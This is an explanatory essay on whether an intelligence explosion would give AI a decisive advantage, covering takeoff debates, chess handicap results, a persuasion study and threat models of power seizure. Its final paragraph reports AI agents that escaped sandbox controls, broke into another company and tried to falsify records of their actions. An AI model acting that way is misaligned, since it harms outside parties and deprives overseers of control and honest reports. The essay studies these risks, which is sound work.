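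In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, also from 2017, Yudkowsky answers that most of these arguments would apply equally well to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee depends on its surroundings too, and the cleverest one has never built a rocket, but that didn't limit what humans could do. He adds that geniuses are a poor guide to machines because their brains are neither a hundred times larger nor ten thousand times faster than anyone else's. This answers Chollet's point about IQ but not the one about culture, because the two sides disagree about what explains the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

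Yudkowsky's best example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself and passed all human players within three days. No person could work out the strategy of Go alone and then beat masters who had inherited centuries of study. AlphaGo Zero shows that one system can overtake what a civilisation has accumulated, at least in some subjects. But a program can play millions of games of Go inside a computer, whereas rediscovering chemistry would take a laboratory.

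He also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves on an internet forum with help from four masters. At chess, a thousand brains together are not a thousand times as good as one. Still, the crowd had to agree on a single move each time, whereas scientists can split a problem into parts and work on all of them at once. Kasparov had also learned from centuries of other people's games, so his skill came partly from civilisation and not only from his own brain.

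### What evolution was selecting for

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who revived some of Hanson's arguments in 2018, considers the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument for a sudden jump in AI but still a weak one. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a 2020 post by the researcher Richard Ngo, quotes his reason. Evolution selected chimpanzees for leaving offspring in the forest, which is largely separate from doing science, developing technology or building on one another's knowledge. Simple changes could therefore have made them much better at technology, but evolution would not have favoured those changes until they also led to more offspring. AI developers care about usefulness the whole time, so they should find the simple improvements early, and progress should be smoother.

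In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, explains this with an imaginary example. He studies physics for years, then takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast because of the mathematics he already knows. A graph of his ability in algebra would show a sudden jump, but the jump would be a poor guide to his progress in physics, which he had been working on all along.

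Ngo gives only a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after an influential book criticised them in 1969. Developers may also train AI on whatever is easy to measure and get other abilities as by-products, much as evolution did. Ngo gives a 45% chance that evolution simply wasn't selecting for culture, and a 40% chance that culture is of little use to an animal until its other abilities are close to human level. If culture's usefulness rises suddenly at some level of ability, selecting for culture from the start would not make progress smooth.

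The record of language models gives some support to both Ngo's argument and Christiano's. Developers trained early models to predict text, and the models also learned to translate and program, as Ngo's argument would suggest. But companies test every new model for useful abilities, and broad measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen fairly steadily, as Christiano's argument would suggest. Models have also gained abilities in a different order than animals did through evolution. They could write essays before they could do many things that a chimpanzee does easily, so there is little reason to expect a moment when AI goes from chimpanzee level to human level.

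Quintin Pope describes another difference between human evolution and AI training in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (a "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in general ability). Evolution adjusts genes a little each generation, but each animal starts learning from nothing, and what it has learned is lost when it dies. Our ancestors advanced rapidly when children could start from what their parents knew. Developers don't discard what an AI has learned each time they adjust it, and a language model begins with a large part of what humanity has written, so it has already made the gain that set humans apart.

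### A society of machines

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas apply the cultural account to AI. They call the idea of a single mind that lifts itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". In their view, every earlier explosion of intelligence came from a new way of combining minds, such as language, writing or bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand how the accounts affected the economy, but the system he worked in could do more than he could. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, which can split into copies, divide up a task and recombine the results.

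The history they cite is less one-sided than they suggest. They note that primate intelligence rose with the size of the social group, but the usual explanation, from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, is that animals in larger groups needed larger brains to keep track of one another. If so, better individual brains and richer social lives developed together, and the pattern can't show that only the social lives mattered.

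They also describe experiments on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their working before they answer. The working often reads like an argument between several people who question and correct one another, though nobody had trained the models to do this. Rewarding a model only for correct answers made the behaviour more common, and the researchers report that encouraging it improved accuracy. This suggests that disagreement helps reasoning, but because a single network writes every side of the argument, it also shows one machine gaining the benefits of a group.

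Whether an AI counts as one mind or a society matters little for the size of the gap, because a million cooperating copies could outdo people just as a single enormous mind could. The distinction matters more for safety. Evans and colleagues want institutions in which AI systems check one another, as courts and legislatures do.

### Copying and the cultural account

The cultural account weakens the argument that a machine slightly cleverer than a person would leave humanity behind, because people who were slightly cleverer than apes didn't achieve much for a very long time. But it gives another reason to expect a large gap, since machines may be far better than people at accumulating knowledge. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on the importance of accurate copying. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten learners on average before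 someone gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through about twenty, and at 99.9% about a thousand. A computer can copy a trained model with almost no errors.

People share knowledge inefficiently, because schooling takes years, speech is slow and work gets duplicated. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine thousands of Einsteins who could share complete skills directly. If humans outdid other apes by sharing knowledge this inefficiently, a population that shares it well might outdo humans by a wide margin, even if none of its members was smarter than Einstein.

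Perfect copying preserves mistakes as well as discoveries, so a society of AI systems would still need ways to find out which of its ideas are true, and some of those involve slow experiments. What one copy learns during a task also doesn't automatically reach the others. Developers have to train it into the next model, or the copies have to leave one another notes, which is closer to how people share what they learn.

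People would also be in a better position than the chimpanzees were, because they can use discoveries they couldn't have made themselves. A chimpanzee can't use a book about farming, but people can read a proof an AI has found or take a drug it has designed. How far AI pulls ahead therefore depends partly on how much of what it learns it can pass on to people, and how much stays in network weights that nobody can interpret.

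## How much practical advantage greater intelligence gives

AI could far exceed human intelligence and still gain less practical advantage from it than people expect. How much it gains depends on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much additional practical success a given increase in intelligence brings. These returns vary greatly from one problem to another, and people who disagree about them are often thinking of different problems.

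### Problems where extra intelligence soon stops helping

Noughts and crosses gives no returns at all beyond a modest level, since even a superintelligence could only draw with a careful ten-year-old.

Weather forecasts can keep improving, but forecasting further ahead requires far more precise measurements. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they make the forecast useless. If these errors double every 1.5 days, they double about 6.7 times in ten days, which multiplies them by about 100 (2^6.7). Forecasting ten days further ahead with the same accuracy therefore takes measurements about 100 times as precise, and twenty days further takes measurements about 10,000 times as precise. A more intelligent forecaster might design better instruments, but someone would still have to install them all over the planet.

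Many planning problems have a similar limit. If the difficulty doubles with each added element, a million times as much computing handles only about 20 more elements, since 2^20 is about a million. A company that could find the best route for 30 deliveries could then find it for about 50.

Naam once used problems like these to argue against a sudden intelligence explosion. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes him as saying that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did when computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet the field is still hard because the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem. His example shows that the size of the problems people can solve grows slowly with computing power, but not how much a slightly better solution is worth.

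### Why imperfect answers and small edges can be enough

Gwern replies that Naam's conclusion depends on a chain of assumptions, most of them doubtful. One doubtful assumption is that an answer must be exact to be useful. Finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is an intractable problem, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible, and few delivery companies would gain much from closing the remaining gap.

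A second assumption, that a limit on all minds also limits the gap between them, doesn't always hold. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots wouldn't have to solve intractable problems to defeat humanity. They would only need better rules of thumb than ours. In chess, for example, machines beat people even though neither can play perfectly.

Small differences in skill can also have large consequences. Gwern gives the example of shipping companies, whose profits are only a few per cent of revenue. A company that spends $97 to earn $100 can raise its profit by about 65% by cutting its costs by 2%. In chess, he calculates that the best program of 2016 would have scored about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and had about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match.

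These examples are mostly contests, where a slightly better competitor can take nearly all of the prize. Outside contests, the same edge may make little difference. A doctor who makes the right diagnosis 1% more often helps about 1% more patients. Small advantages also accumulate only if the contest is repeated and rivals don't copy the winner's methods. Gwern's essay convincingly answers the claim that complexity theory alone makes AI harmless, but it doesn't establish how large the returns to intelligence are. He says that estimating them would take a much more detailed analysis.

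Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, gives a reason to expect greater intelligence to bring large gains in big projects, even without a rival. A less talented programmer may choose a plan with twice as many steps and take twice as long over each, so the project takes four times as long. If there were five layers of planning and each doubled the time, the project would take 32 times as long. The essay also describes jobs where talent hardly matters, such as working on an assembly line that moves at a fixed speed.

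### Chess games with a handicap

Handicap games show how much skill can make up for a lack of resources. In chess, the stronger player removes a piece before the game starts. "Second Thoughts" claimed that a computer playing without its queen couldn't beat the human champion, and cited this as a sign that the machine's advantage at chess was large but not overwhelming.

Since then, volunteers have adapted the chess program Leela to play with a handicap. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, they first adjusted a setting called "contempt", which makes a program assume that its opponent is weaker. Later they trained networks for particular handicaps, and these were much stronger. Tests with an ordinary program therefore underestimate how much skill can make up for missing material.

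The table combines results from four reports. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) describes three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo) quotes a post by Kaufman about the former world number five Jaan Ehlvest, who was 63 at the time. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) covers 31 games at a rook handicap against club players and masters. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) covers an open challenge in which Leela gave up its queen and its opponent gave up a knight.

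| Human side | Leela's handicap | Time for each human player | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura | Queen | Bullet (under three minutes) | Drawn match |
| Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Leela won 9.5 to 4.5 |
| Nakamura | Knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | Leela won 14 to 2 |
| Ehlvest | Queen | 3 minutes | Leela won 3 to 1 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 |
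| Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Xiong won 20 to 14 |

Xiong was the only person to win the queen-for-knight challenge, although several other grandmasters tried. All of these reports come from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, so they aren't independent. But he names the strongest opponents, and anyone can replay many of the games online.

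Second Thoughts is probably still right about the champion in a slow game. Kaufman estimates that a person with an extra queen needs to be close to international master, the rank below grandmaster, to break even against Leela in blitz, and the champion is far stronger than that. But the champion's advantage is smaller than the essay implied, and the best humans lose at blitz when they have an extra rook instead of a queen.

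Human players do much better against Leela when they have more time. Leela played at blitz speed in Jerusalem, but its opponents had an hour and a half each. Its results there corresponded to a rating of 2,321, compared with 2,909 in blitz games at the same handicap against some of the world's top 50 players. By the rating formula, that gap means odds of about 30 to 1. The people who won in Jerusalem all had accuracy scores of at least 97%. They exchanged pieces and simplified the position, while Leela kept it as complicated as it could and relied on their mistakes.

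The chess comparison suggests that people would do best in any conflict with AI by slowing things down and keeping them simple, but they might not be able to choose the pace. The comparison also has a deeper weakness. In a real conflict, people could call for help, acquire more resources or switch off the opponent, which a chess player can't do, and an AI could do things that nobody had known were possible.

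### Amodei's five limits

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, listed what holds back even a very intelligent AI. Extra pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes, and Amodei applied this idea from economics to AI by asking what it would need besides intelligence.

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| The speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so experiments on them take time |
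| Missing data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead |
| People and institutions | Clinical trials have legal requirements, and many people distrust new technology |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light |

Amodei thought these limits would matter most at first, and that greater intelligence would gradually make it possible to get around most of them, though not around physical law. He guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. The forecast comes from someone who sells AI, but it is far more modest than the speeds derived from the growth equations because he accounted for the delays.

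Slow experiments limit the gains from thinking faster more than the gains from thinking better. For example, developing a drug might take ten rounds of animal experiments, each lasting six months. A mind that thinks infinitely fast but chooses the same experiments still needs five years, while one that chooses better experiments and needs only three rounds finishes in a year and a half.

It is hard to know how many rounds better thinking could save. Second Thoughts leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would make AI research three times as productive or a thousand times. The low figure would be right if each discovery depends on a lot of routine work done first, while the high figure would require people to be constantly missing breakthroughs they could have made with the data they already have. The essay's best example of such a breakthrough is general relativity, which physicists didn't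 need to explain the observations of the time and might not have found until much later without Einstein, but one example can't show how many other breakthroughs people are missing.

### Whether people are already near the ceiling

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that comparing AI with an unaided human mind is a mistake. People have much the same brains as in prehistoric times but are vastly more powerful because they have better tools, and AI is one of those tools. They also expect few important tasks to resemble chess, where machines are far better than people. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

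The point about tools holds only while the person adds something. Teams of a person and a chess program used to beat programs playing alone, but Gwern reports that by 2018 such teams no longer had any advantage. A person with a chess program is still as strong as the program, so people with AI needn't fall behind AI if their systems do what they ask. They could still fall behind an AI that escapes human control, or a rival with a better AI.

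**Forecasting** has a ceiling because some events are partly a matter of luck. Forecasters often measure their accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If certain events happen 80% of the time, someone who always says 80% gets an average score of 0.16, and someone who always says 70% gets 0.17. Correcting a ten-point error therefore improves the score by only 0.01.

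But the best possible score depends on what the forecaster knows. If a better forecaster could divide the same events into a larger group that happens 95% of the time and a smaller one that happens 35% of the time, the average score would fall to about 0.09. A small improvement in accuracy can also be worth a lot. Suppose that a bookmaker's prices imply a 70% chance when the true chance is 80%. A gambler who stakes a third of her money on each bet gains a seventh of her money when she wins and loses a third of it when she loses. If she wins 80 bets out of 100, she ends up with about 13 times what she started with, although the bookmaker would probably notice and change the prices before she had placed that many bets.

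So far, the evidence on AI forecasting doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. On ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best language model in October 2025 scored about 0.10, compared with 0.08 for "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records (lower scores are better). The institute extrapolated that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Even if they have, matching the best people is consistent with a ceiling near human level. To show that the ceiling is higher, AI would have to beat teams of trained forecasters by a clear margin.

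**Persuasion** has been tested much better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with almost 7,000 people and 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

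The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics themselves, could spend eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for the second experiment after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
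|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No human persuader beat the AI average by more than chance would explain. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

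These results make it hard to believe that the best human persuaders are close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be in written conversation. They don't directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since people who change their minds about a policy aren't acting against their own interests, and those who give away part of a £1 bonus barely are. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

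The AI's advantage over the coached debaters came from writing more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead disappeared, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

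So the AI was not detectably better than the best debaters at choosing what to say in a short message. It won by writing faster and writing more. This fits the idea that better thinking adds little to persuasiveness, but it offers little reassurance to anyone worried about AI's influence, because an AI outside an experiment can write at full speed. The result also supports the point about tools, since a debater who could send the AI's messages would presumably have done as well as the AI.

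### Solutions that people would not recognise

Lists of limits can cover only the obstacles and methods that people know about. In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in 1517. The machine compresses a gas, which heats it, lets the heat escape outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, which cools it. Someone in 1517 wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature, so they could study every part of the design and still not see why it would cool a house.

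A much more intelligent mind might use regularities that we don't know. If so, we can't work out what it could do by listing the strategies we can think of, just as a person in 1517 couldn't have listed all the ways we now cool a house. We know every legal move in chess, but we have no such list for biology, human psychology or computer security.

The example also has weaknesses. It took five centuries of experiments to get from 1517 to the air conditioner, and a civilisation of people with much the same brains as those in 1517 did them. A superintelligence might need to do many experiments too, in which case Amodei's first two limits would apply. People also know far more about everyday physics than they did in 1517, so there may be fewer surprises left. And conservation of energy applies to air conditioners as it does to everything else, so some limits hold even for methods nobody has thought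 of.

Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust confident claims that a superintelligence couldn't do something, unless those claims follow from well-established physics. But it gives no way to estimate how many useful surprises exist. Someone could use it to defend almost any prediction about AI, including contradictory ones.

### From an advantage to decisive power

To gain decisive power, an AI or the people who control it would have to overcome everyone who might resist. Chan and colleagues fear that an intelligence explosion would erode checks on power, and they describe several ways those checks might fail.

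A country with a modest lead in military research could turn it into a decisive one, for instance in cyberwarfare. Its rivals might anticipate this and attack first. Someone with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade a few important decision-makers. Hackenburg's results suggest that such influence might not last, but it would only need to last long enough to change one vote or order.

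The third danger doesn't depend on high returns to intelligence, so it would remain even if AI couldn't far surpass people at strategy or persuasion. Leaders who want to seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of those people may refuse. Machines would only have to be competent and obedient to do these jobs, and leaders would then need fewer people to agree.

Chan and colleagues also list reasons why an advantage might not become decisive, including the slow physical work of putting new technology to use. An AI might design a new weapon in an afternoon, but a country would still have to obtain the materials, test the design and build enough copies to matter. Other countries could use that time to respond, if they noticed. The delay gives less protection against cyberattacks because they don't require manufacturing.

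Capabilities also spread to rivals. Chan and colleagues cite a finding from May 2026 that freely downloadable models were about four months behind the best private ones. The advantage from a four-month lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability on some scale doubles every four months, the leader is ahead by a factor of two. If progress became ten times as fast and rivals were still four months behind, the factor would be 2^10, or about 1,000. If rivals could also catch up ten times as fast, it would still be two. An explosion is more likely to produce a decisive lead if the leader can keep its methods secret, which is easier when its AI systems do the research and fewer people know how the methods work.

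AI can help defenders as well as attackers. In cybersecurity, both sides can work at the speed of software, so defences might keep up, although organisations can take a long time to install fixes. Biology is less favourable to defenders. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

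In July 2026, a group of AI agents got past the controls of two technology companies without any physical resources of their own. OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work on separate cybersecurity tests. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through an improvised message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. They still ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI was able to contain them. Chan and colleagues worry that more capable systems could keep running on computers outside their developer's control, where no one could simply switch them off.
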